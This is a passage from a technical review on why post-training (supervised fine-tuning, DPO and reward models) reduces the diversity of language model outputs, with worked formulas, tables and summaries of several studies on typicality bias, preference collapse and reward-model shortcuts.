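To rule out the reasoning format as a cause, Karouzos and colleagues also ran the Think models with an empty reasoning block, which makes them answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for twelve of the fifteen tasks, where Think-SFT averages 0.121 both with and without reasoning. On the three summarization tasks, however, the average rises from 0.114 to 0.248 without reasoning, close to the 0.258 of Instruct-SFT. The summaries also got worse, with the win rate on CNN/DailyMail falling from 97% to 56%, so much of the added variety may be worthless. Even so, the format could account for most of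 the gap between the two SFT models on summarization, which the paper attributes to their data.

About 30% of the text in HumanEval's problems matches text in Instruct's SFT data, and a model that has memorized a solution will repeat it. This overlap can't explain the main result, because outputs also became less diverse on the stories, the prompts about contested values and the summaries, which have almost no overlap with the SFT data.

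### Why other studies blame preference training

Peeperkorn and colleagues studied two older models from the same developer, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, and concluded instead that DPO was mainly responsible for the loss of diversity and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect. They also used story prompts from WritingPrompts, generating 50 stories for each of 53 prompts at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They compared these with 2,650 stories by people.

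The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. When Peeperkorn and colleagues scored each prompt's stories separately, as the Olmo 3 study does, diversity declined at both SFT and DPO. The much steeper drop at DPO appeared in two measures that pool the stories from all prompts and compare them with human writing. One of these, Recall, draws a sphere around each generated story in embedding space, reaching to that story's third-nearest neighbor, and counts how many human stories fall inside at least one sphere. Recall falls when generated stories crowd together, but also when they move away from human style while remaining just as varied. The other measure, MAUVE, compares the overall distributions of generated and human stories and cannot separate diversity from quality.

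Each of the 50 stories also began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. This was necessary to get usable stories from the base models, but it gave every model's stories some variety that the model did not produce. The losses at both stages are therefore probably larger than measured.

The SFT data differed too. The two older models date from 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 was released, so they cannot have been trained on its reasoning traces. If their SFT data were broader, they would have had more diversity left for DPO to remove. Olmo 3's Instruct lineage lost more diversity at DPO than its Think lineage did, which is consistent with this explanation. On stories, however, Instruct lost 49 points at SFT and only 9 at DPO.

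In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) followed models through each step of a controlled pipeline. They distinguished token-level diversity, the spread of the model's predictions for the next token, from output-level diversity, which is how much complete answers differ. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study traced the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward-based step.

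The two kinds of diversity are connected by an identity. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the entropies of its next-token distributions, averaged over the model's own answers:

H(Y) = Σₜ E[H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)]

If token-level and output-level scores disagree, it must be because they measure different things. A semantic score ignores variation between synonyms, while token entropy counts it. A longer answer also adds more terms to the sum of token entropies. Researchers may also compute token entropy on human-written text, where the model's predictions can be far more uncertain than on its own answers. A training stage that makes answers longer and better phrased but settles on one idea could raise token entropy and lower the semantic score.

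In mathematical reasoning, too, the loss comes from SFT. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that as SFT raised the accuracy of single attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts was correct (pass@k) quickly fell. Later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Pass@k can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises because it also depends on how accuracy is spread over problems. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has the same single-attempt accuracy but a pass@8 of 50%.

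Olmo 3 did not show this pattern at sixteen attempts. Between the base model and Think-SFT, pass@16 rose from 76% to 79% on algebra and from 50% to 60% on geometry, though it fell from 29% to 22% on TruthfulQA. The reasoning data may have taught Think to solve problems that the base model could not, which would offset the loss of diversity among its attempts.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested SFT without subsequent preference training. They point out that O'Mahony and colleagues had worked mainly with small Pythia models, and they fine-tuned six larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on the Alpaca instruction dataset. The table shows self-BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher values mean the answers share more phrases.

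| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after | Short instructions, before SFT | Short instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen 3 on stories. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that this model had already been post-trained and kept trying to reason step by step. The other five models started at very different levels of quality but ended with almost the same overlap, except for Pythia on short instructions. We would expect this if the models were all approaching the diversity of the same dataset.

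These results make it hard to attribute the loss of diversity to one stage. SFT reduces diversity in every study that directly compares it with a base model, and the reduction is large when the SFT data come from few sources. DPO then reduces it further, by an amount that depends on the preference pairs and on how much diversity remains after SFT. The large drop that Kirk and colleagues found between SFT and RLHF is consistent with this account, since it measures only the loss after SFT.

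### How imitation can narrow a model

At first sight, SFT should not reduce diversity at all. It minimizes the average of −log q(y|x) over the example answers, where q is the model. If the examples come from a distribution p, the expected loss is

E[−log q(y|x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution q equals the data distribution p. At that minimum, the model's outputs are exactly as diverse as the data.

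The KL divergence in SFT averages over the data's answers, so it heavily penalizes a model for omitting them. Putting 99% of the model's probability on answers that make up a tenth of the data, and spreading the remaining 1% over the rest, adds 3.8 nats to the SFT loss. In preference training with a beta of 0.05, the penalty for the same shift away from the reference model is only 0.11 units of reward.

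If a model's output is less varied after SFT, either the SFT data are narrower than the base model's output or the model has not learned the data accurately.

The simplest explanation for the loss of diversity at SFT is narrow data. A base model is trained on all kinds of web text and may continue a question with an answer, another question or an advertisement. SFT data contain only answers, usually in one helpful tone. Synthetic data are narrower still because they reproduce the patterns of the models that generated them. Using more of these teacher models adds diversity only if their answer distributions differ. If m teachers contribute equally and have no answers in common, the collision probability of the mixture is their average collision probability divided by m, so two such teachers double the effective number of answers.

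In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) took about 15,000 prompts with human answers and had language models answer the same prompts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on answers from one model, from four models or from people. The Olmo 3 lineages cannot substitute for this experiment. The human answers shared fewer phrases with one another than the synthetic ones did, scoring 89 against 80 on an inverted self-BLEU scale.

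The study's main measure is the perplexity that the original Llama model assigns to the fine-tuned model's answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the original model would also have been likely to give those answers. For the eight-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after four sources and 2.68 after human data. The original model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.30. Four sources gave a higher perplexity than one in all four of the study's comparisons, which covered two sizes of fine-tuned model and three sizes of source model.

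This supports the idea that more sources preserve more variety, with two reservations. Perplexity under the original model measures how far the answers have moved from that model's typical output, not how much they differ from one another. The single source was also always a Llama model, so Llama was trained on its own output or a close relative's. A test with a single unrelated teacher would separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of their similarity to the model being trained.

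The chat template in the SFT data can also narrow output. A template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. During SFT it appears only with assistant-style answers, so the model learns to give such answers whenever the markers appear. Peeperkorn and colleagues asked five post-trained models for stories, once with the template and once as plain text to continue. The template reduced diversity on every measure except the word-level score of Llama 3.1, so the same weights could still produce more varied stories without it.

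Prompt templates complicate measurements of how much diversity SFT removes. Researchers usually give the base model a plain prompt and the SFT model a templated one, so the measured difference includes the template's effect. In the tilted-distribution formula, the prompt x includes the template, so the reference model's diversity has to be measured with the same template markers that preference training uses.

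The remaining explanation is that the model has not learned its data accurately. Most SFT datasets contain one answer per prompt, and the loss on that prompt alone is lowest if the model always gives that answer. The model has to generalize from similar prompts to learn that other answers are possible, and it may pick up the common patterns long before the rare ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the lost diversity both to this neglect of rare patterns and to the model forgetting what it knew before SFT. In their experiments, changing the loss function while keeping the data the same cut self-BLEU on short instructions from about 45 to about 21 in most models, so the data alone do not determine how much diversity is lost. The result is weaker evidence that forgetting is a cause, because the modified loss favors a flatter distribution than the data's and would raise diversity even in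 a model that had forgotten nothing.

### Diversity relative to the data

To separate narrow data from inaccurate learning, a researcher has to compare the model with the distribution it was supposed to learn. Skobelev and colleagues do this with the collision ratio,

R = C(q) / C(p)

where C(q) is the collision probability of the model and C(p) that of the target population. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as diverse as its target. At 2 it offers half as many effective choices, and below 1 it is more varied than it should be.

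Training on a finite sample gives a slightly different model each time. Let b(a) be the average probability that such models give to answer a, minus its true probability p(a). For exact matches, the expected ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (V + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)) / C(p)

where V is the variance of the model's probabilities between training runs, added up over all answers. The variance and the squared bias can only push the ratio up. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call target-bias alignment, can have either sign. It is positive when the models give too much probability to answers that are already common, and negative when they give too much to rare ones.

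If the target is an even split between two answers, and half of all training runs produce a 70–30 split and the other half a 30–70 split, the models are right on average and both bias terms are zero. But each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50, so random error alone reduces diversity and raises R to 1.16. If the target is instead a 90–10 split and every model gives 50–50, the squared bias adds 0.32 to the target's collision probability of 0.82 and the alignment term subtracts 0.64, which leaves 0.50. R is then 0.50/0.82, or 0.61, which means the models are too diverse.

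How large can the error be? Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

and that this also holds when similarity replaces exact coincidence. KL(p ‖ q) is the part of the SFT loss that training can reduce, so a model that comes close enough to the minimum must have nearly the right diversity. A preference-trained policy has no comparable guarantee at a small beta.

The bound is little help for long answers. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, and the bound is uninformative once that sum reaches 1 nat. For a 500-token answer, the average divergence per token would have to stay below 0.002 nats.

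Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly, so that they could see the three terms separately. They trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random weights were too diverse at the smallest sample size and too repetitive at most larger ones. For another language, they started from models that already favored a few common tokens. With 500 training sequences, these models had a collision ratio of about 4.5, mostly because of variance between runs. The alignment term never contributed more than 31% of the excess.

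The researchers then tested four instruction-tuned models, with two to four billion parameters, on real survey data. They gave each model a description of a demographic group and a question from one of three large opinion surveys, then compared its answer probabilities with the answers of people in that group. Before any fine-tuning on the surveys, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers had between a third and two-thirds of the variety of the human answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1.

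Fine-tuning on a small number of human answers made Qwen3.5-2B worse. Its median ratio on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. They remained close to it when compared with respondents whose answers were not used in training. The models' answer distributions also moved much closer to the human ones, so the match went beyond the amount of variety.

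Skobelev and colleagues found the same result for programs. They sampled 32 programs for each of up to 2,647 problems and compared their structural diversity with that of solutions people had submitted. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models were more varied than people and the two Gemma models were less varied, with median ratios of model to human diversity from 0.74 to 1.64. After fine-tuning on human solutions, all four ratios were closer to 1.

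These experiments show that SFT does not inherently narrow a model when it has enough examples from a varied target. The surveys contain many people's answers to the same question, whereas a typical chat SFT dataset has one answer per prompt, often from a model that is itself repetitive. A model that learned such data perfectly would have a collision ratio of 1 and still seem narrow to its users.

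Think-SFT may be such a case. It was trained on 2.3 million examples, so too little variety in the data seems a more plausible explanation for its lost diversity than too little data. Karouzos and colleagues compare it with the base model but not with its two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Sampling each teacher sixteen times on the same prompts would show whether Think-SFT reproduces their diversity.

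The same bookkeeping extends to preference training. Skobelev and colleagues split the gap between a preference-trained model and a human population into two parts: how far the model is from the tilted distribution, and how far the tilted distribution is from people. Adding and subtracting the reference model's collision probability splits the gap once more:

C(trained) − C(human) = [C(trained) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(π₀)] + [C(π₀) − C(human)]

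The last bracket is the gap that SFT leaves, and samples from the reference model and from people are enough to estimate it. The middle bracket is the effect the formula predicts. Computing it also requires beta and the rewards the model was trained on, including any errors in them.

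## How preference data and reward models narrow the target

Diversity lost to a biased reward is consistent with the tilted-distribution formula, because the formula applies to any reward. If the reward favors familiar phrasing or bulleted lists, the predicted distribution gives them more probability, so a model can match the formula exactly and still be much narrower than its raters would like. It is harder to tell how much of the narrowing comes from bias in the reward and how much from a beta so small that even a fair reward puts nearly all the probability on a few outputs.

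A reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will reproduce their biases. A reward model can also mistakenly learn a preference that raters do not have. More comparisons can correct such mistakes, but, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a bias that raters share persists however much data developers collect.

### Typicality bias

People tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this makes raters favor conventional text, and that the resulting typicality bias is a major cause of lost diversity. They model the reward as

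r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

where q is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution turns exp(α log π₀(y)/β) into π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so the target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the exponent works like a sampling temperature of β/(α + β), applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Any two answers with the same reward still keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, but equally good answers now receive different rewards.

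In the entropy identity, the bias also adds α times the variance of log π₀ to the covariance between reward and log reference probability. Entropy therefore starts to fall as soon as training puts any weight on the reward, unless the better answers tend to be the less likely ones. A reward unrelated to reference probability does not lower entropy immediately.

In a hypothetical example, four equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.05. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy.

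| | Exponent | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, any beta | 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.60 |
| Beta 1 | 1.05 | 0.407 | 0.301 | 0.197 | 0.095 | 3.56 |
| Beta 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.470 | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.059 | 3.26 |
| Beta 0.05 | 2 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 2.94 |
| Beta 0.01 | 6 | 0.838 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.0002 | 1.63 |

The loss of diversity here can't be divided into a share due to the bias and a share due to beta, because without the bias no value of beta would narrow the distribution, and with a beta of 1 the bias would hardly matter.

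### The size of the bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs, and tested whether the answer with the higher per-token likelihood under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49, respectively.

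Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and completeness, and base models may assign higher probability to clear writing, so part of α could be a reasonable preference for better text. This problem is worse in the other four datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, where they could not match answers on correctness. In those datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.

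The HelpSteer estimate of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The published odds imply that a one-standard-deviation difference between two answers is about 0.6 nats per token, or roughly 120 nats over 200 tokens. A difference of that size raised the odds in favor of the more typical answer by only 42%. If α were 0.57 for the whole answer's log-probability, raters would almost never choose the less typical answer.

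For answers of T tokens, the exponent consistent with the HelpSteer fit is 1 + α/(βT). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, it is 3.85 for a two-token answer and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the exponent for the 200-token answer to 1.29. Typicality bias of this strength could severely narrow a model's choice of a name or a number, but on its own it would affect a page of prose about as much as a slightly lower temperature. This assumes that raters respond to average familiarity. If they react mainly to a familiar plot or a stock character, which may depend on a few dozen tokens, the loss of variety in meaning could be larger than calculated here.

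A smaller mismatch is that Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, while π₀ in preference training is usually an SFT model. If raters favor text to which a base model b assigns high probability, the target is π₀ · b^(α/β) · exp(q/β). This target is narrower than π₀ to the extent that π₀ and b assign high probability to the same answers.

Developers increasingly replace human raters with models, which may not share the human bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had checkpoints from two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, choose the better of two short stories. An α of 0.57 would mean that, near an even choice, one nat per token of extra predictability raises a story's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points. The increase was 5 to 7 points for the OLMo 2 judges, while the Zephyr judges showed an effect of 2 to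 8 points in the opposite direction. Only the OLMo 2 base model's preference was clearly different from zero. Post-training did not detectably strengthen the preference for predictable stories in either family, but the test used only ten prompts, so the margin of error is wide. The judges were also small, and the result may not carry over to the models that label today's preference data.

### Typicality at each training stage

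Typicality bias in preference data can only act once preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 on poems, measuring diversity as one minus mean cosine similarity. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 71% of the total drop came before any training on preference pairs. DPO then roughly halved the remaining diversity. Typicality bias could help explain that second drop, but so could a small beta with unbiased rewards.

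Studies differ on how much diversity is lost at each stage. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the sampled answers fell into a single cluster of meaning for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions.

A more specific check is whether preference training makes text more typical. If the reward favors answers that are likely under the reference model, the tilted distribution should produce more of them. Nik Khah and Bahreini used each family's base model to measure the average surprisal per token of the other family's stories. Compared with stories from the writing model's own base model, surprisal was 9.2% lower after SFT for OLMo 2 and 24.9% lower for Zephyr. After DPO, it was 7.0% and 24.0% lower than for the base models' stories, so DPO made the stories slightly less predictable than they were after SFT,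 if it changed them at all.

That fits poorly with the theory, especially for Zephyr, whose DPO data come from UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues found a preference for likely text. But the model used to measure predictability was not Zephyr's own reference model, and predictability to another model is not the same as diversity.

### What prompting can recover

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to restore variety without retraining the model. Their Verbalized Sampling prompt asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. On creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of asking for one answer at a time. When people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories.

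In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked for the names of US states. Direct requests kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12). This shows that the model retained knowledge of the alternatives after post-training.

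This does not identify typicality bias as the cause. Under the formula, any answer that the reference model can give remains possible at every positive beta, whether or not the reward is biased. SFT can also change a model's default outputs without removing its ability to produce others. In the Tulu results, Verbalized Sampling gave a diversity of about 30% at every stage, including after SFT, where direct requests gave 20.8%. Preference training had not started at that stage, so some of the variety that the prompt recovers was not lost to biased preferences.

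A request for five jokes is also a different prompt, and its answer is a list. The model conditions each joke on the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. If it returned the same five jokes every time, the pooled jokes would have an effective number of 5 even though the model had only one answer to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume something like this in their explanation, where the model is as collapsed on the new prompt as on the old one, but its most likely response is now a varied list.

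Most of the gain may come from asking for a list. In the human ratings, a plain request for several jokes scored 2.93, almost as high as the 3.01 for a request that also asked for probabilities, though the probabilities seemed to help more on poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of request on simple questions with many correct answers. When models could give up to 1,000 answers, asking for probabilities raised the share of correct answers found by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 96.5% to 97.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 94.1% to 92.2%.

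Models can also describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For five of six common distribution types, the same model correctly identified the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time. The best method without training removed only 19% of the sampling error. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on behavioral tasks, where most general-purpose models' stated distributions were closer to human answers than their sampled ones. Repetitive samples are therefore poor evidence that a model has lost information about the alternatives.

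But prompting does not recover all of the lost diversity. After DPO, Tulu prompted with Verbalized Sampling had about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some of a post-trained model's layers with the pretrained ones. Given the same Verbalized Sampling prompt, the modified model produced more varied answers than the unmodified one. Post-training evidently changed the weights in ways this prompt cannot reverse.

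### Divided preferences

Now suppose that the reward has no bias at all, and that the reward model learns exactly what share of raters prefers each of two answers. The tilted distribution still raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this result in terms of the shares themselves:

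π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y.

With a 60–40 split, a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the odds are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table gives results for the same split at other values of beta. The effective number is 1 divided by the collision probability.

| Beta | Odds for the majority answer | Its share of outputs | Effective number |
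|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

Slocum and colleagues say beta is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so ordinary training settings turn a modest majority preference into nearly unanimous outputs. They extend the result to more than two answers, with p(y) as the share of people who like y best. One of their examples is a survey question on how to reduce income inequality, with four options chosen by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the formula gives the most popular option 99.996% of the outputs.

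Slocum and colleagues also suggest that the optimal policy would nearly always choose the same one of two synonyms that raters like about equally. That is too strong at a beta of 0.1, where a 52–48 split in raters' preferences gives the favored synonym odds of only 2.2 to 1. At a beta of 0.01, the odds are about 3,000 to 1.

Sharpening can help or harm, depending on why raters disagree. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish a population with two settled opinions from one that shares an opinion and makes mistakes. Two raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a common preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to noise. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of about 76–24, which a beta of 0.1 turns into odds of more than 70,000 to 1. This works like a majority vote and improves the answers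 if the minority choices are errors, but it fails about a quarter of users if those choices reflect different tastes.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually ignores minority preferences. They attribute it to the reference model and stress that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. At a beta of 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by the raters' odds. If the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and 70% of raters prefer the other, the trained model still gives the first answer 79% of the time.

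Collapse in this sense means that the trained model fails to match the raters' preferences, which can happen without a loss of diversity. In the example, the trained model's outputs are more varied than the reference model's. The formula also predicts this mismatch.

To show that such imbalances are common, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One response was usually far more likely than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Their observation is therefore weak evidence about variety in content, because a long response can be far less likely than a short one and still be one of many similar responses whose combined probability is high.

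Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the raters' preferences regardless of the reference model. Applied directly, this produced unnatural text, because the reference model's low probabilities no longer suppressed the vast number of meaningless strings. The trained OPT model had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They then limited the entropy reward to responses with reasonably high probability under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

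This version matched the reward model better. The KL divergence between the trained model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But the reported entropy was lower than under ordinary RLHF in all eighteen settings, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reduce diversity. The entropy figures seem to be per token, since they are near 1 nat for responses of over 100 tokens. The new method's responses were much longer, often about double, so the entropy of whole responses may have risen. Without a semantic measure, it is unclear whether matching preferences made the content more varied.

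### Surface features that reward models overvalue

Reward models can also learn shortcuts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature and change nothing else. They compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with the majority vote of three people.

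Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of comparisons. They chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Flattery was mainly a problem for the general-purpose models, which chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

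The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset used to train the four reward models, when only one answer was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models appear to have exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

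Under the formula, a small imbalance in the preference data could have a large effect. If the 65.5% figure reflected a constant reward for lists, a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a list by about 609. A model that starts out using lists in 10% of its answers would then use them in 98.5%. For jargon, the same calculation gives a rise from 10% to 39%. These are rough upper-end illustrations, because structured answers in the data may also have been better in other ways. The 89.5% figure can't be used this way because it measures only how often the list scored higher, and the formula requires the size of the difference.

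A bias that applies to every prompt especially harms across-input diversity. Suppose the reference model uses lists 5% of the time on half of all prompts, such as requests for advice on a personal problem, and 95% of the time on the other half, such as requests for recipes. Multiplying the odds by 609 raises these rates to 97% and 99.99%. The variety of formats for any one prompt changes little, because the model already used one format nearly all the time. But across prompts, the effective number of formats (one over the collision probability) drops from 2 to 1.03. A bias toward a particular fact or character would instead narrow the answers to each prompt, while answers to different prompts would still differ.

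Kirk and colleagues saw almost no loss of across-input diversity in their OPT summarizers, but this does not rule out this mechanism, because short summaries leave little room for lists or flattery and embeddings mostly reflect the topic. Testing for it would require counting formats and stock phrases across many kinds of request.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the preference models and did not train policies on them, so the effect on diversity is inferred from the formula. The effect of typicality bias is also inferred. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in preference data and linked it to trained models by algebra and by the drop in diversity after DPO. Dierking and colleagues' experiment with one-sided rewards on everyday dilemmas comes closest to a direct test, but that bias was deliberate and total, unlike a rater's slight preference for familiar phrasing.

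A better test could use the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned on extra comparisons penalizing the five features. The fine-tuning cut the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with almost no change on a general benchmark. The test would train one policy on an original reward model and another on its corrected version, starting from the same reference model, and repeat this at several betas. Comparing the two policies would show how much diversity the bias removes. The two reward models would need the same reward scale, because shrinking the reward gaps has the same effect as raising beta.

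## Whether training reaches the predicted distribution

Preference training ends at the tilted distribution only if the optimizer is perfect and the model is flexible enough to represent that distribution. Real runs stop after a limited number of noisy updates. At a small beta, the objective barely penalizes a policy for dropping answers, so a run can raise the reward and still lose far more diversity than the formula predicts. A run can also stop before it reaches the target and stay more diverse than predicted. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs an estimate of the target that does not depend on the training run.

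### Estimating the target by sampling

The simplest estimate needs only the reference model and the reward model. Draw n answers to a prompt from the reference model, score them, and give each answer yᵢ the weight

wᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/β)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the answer's estimated share under the tilted distribution, and the unknown Z cancels. Adding up the shares of answers with the same meaning estimates how often that meaning would appear under the tilted distribution. A researcher can also redraw answers in proportion to their weights and apply any diversity measure to the result, using the same original samples for every beta.

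The estimate is only as good as its effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single answer has all the weight. If the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is about n · exp(−σ²/β²). With 10,000 answers, that is about 3,700 when beta equals σ, but only about 180 when beta is half of σ.

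Reweighting the 10,000 samples breaks down when beta is a quarter of σ. The target's average reward is then four standard deviations above the reference model's, a level that only about one reference answer in 32,000 reaches. The samples probably don't include a single answer that good, and a few of the highest-scoring ones get most of the weight. The weighted sample would therefore suggest that the formula predicts near-total collapse. But the target's KL divergence from the reference model is only 8 nats. If the reference model's entropy is 100 nats and the reward is unrelated to how likely an answer is, the target's entropy is still 92 nats. A researcher who doesn't check the effective sample size could mistake the effect of having too few samples for a loss of diversity predicted by the formula.

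Verifiable rewards avoid this problem. As beta shrinks, the weights of wrong answers fall toward zero while correct answers stay equally weighted, so the effective sample size levels off at the number of correct answers. A model that is right 10% of the time gives about 1,000 useful answers out of 10,000, however small beta is. This makes the formula easy to test when a program checks the answers, though it remains hard to test with preference rewards at the usual betas.

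More elaborate samplers can help. The main example is *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which treats the tilted distribution as the target for sequential Monte Carlo. This method builds many answers in parallel, copying promising partial answers and dropping weak ones. A "twist" function estimates how promising each partial answer is. The method also gives a lower bound on log Z. If an upper bound is available too, the gap between the bounds limits the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the target.

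An estimate of log Z also makes it possible to measure how far a trained policy is from its target. Rearranging the objective gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

where J(π) is the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. Samples from the policy are enough to estimate J(π), and the average weight of the reference samples estimates Z. With too few reference samples, this estimate of log Z is too low on average, and so is the distance. The calculation can therefore reveal that training missed the target, but a small result does not prove that training reached it.

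Published comparisons of trained policies with the predicted distribution seem to come mostly from models small enough that every possible output can be listed. In his three-token experiment, Dymetman compared the trained policy with the reference model restricted to correct sequences, which the predicted distribution approaches as the penalty weight beta shrinks. He measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. As beta shrank, the distance first fell, then rose to about 0.67. A policy with the same limitations could have come within about 0.37.

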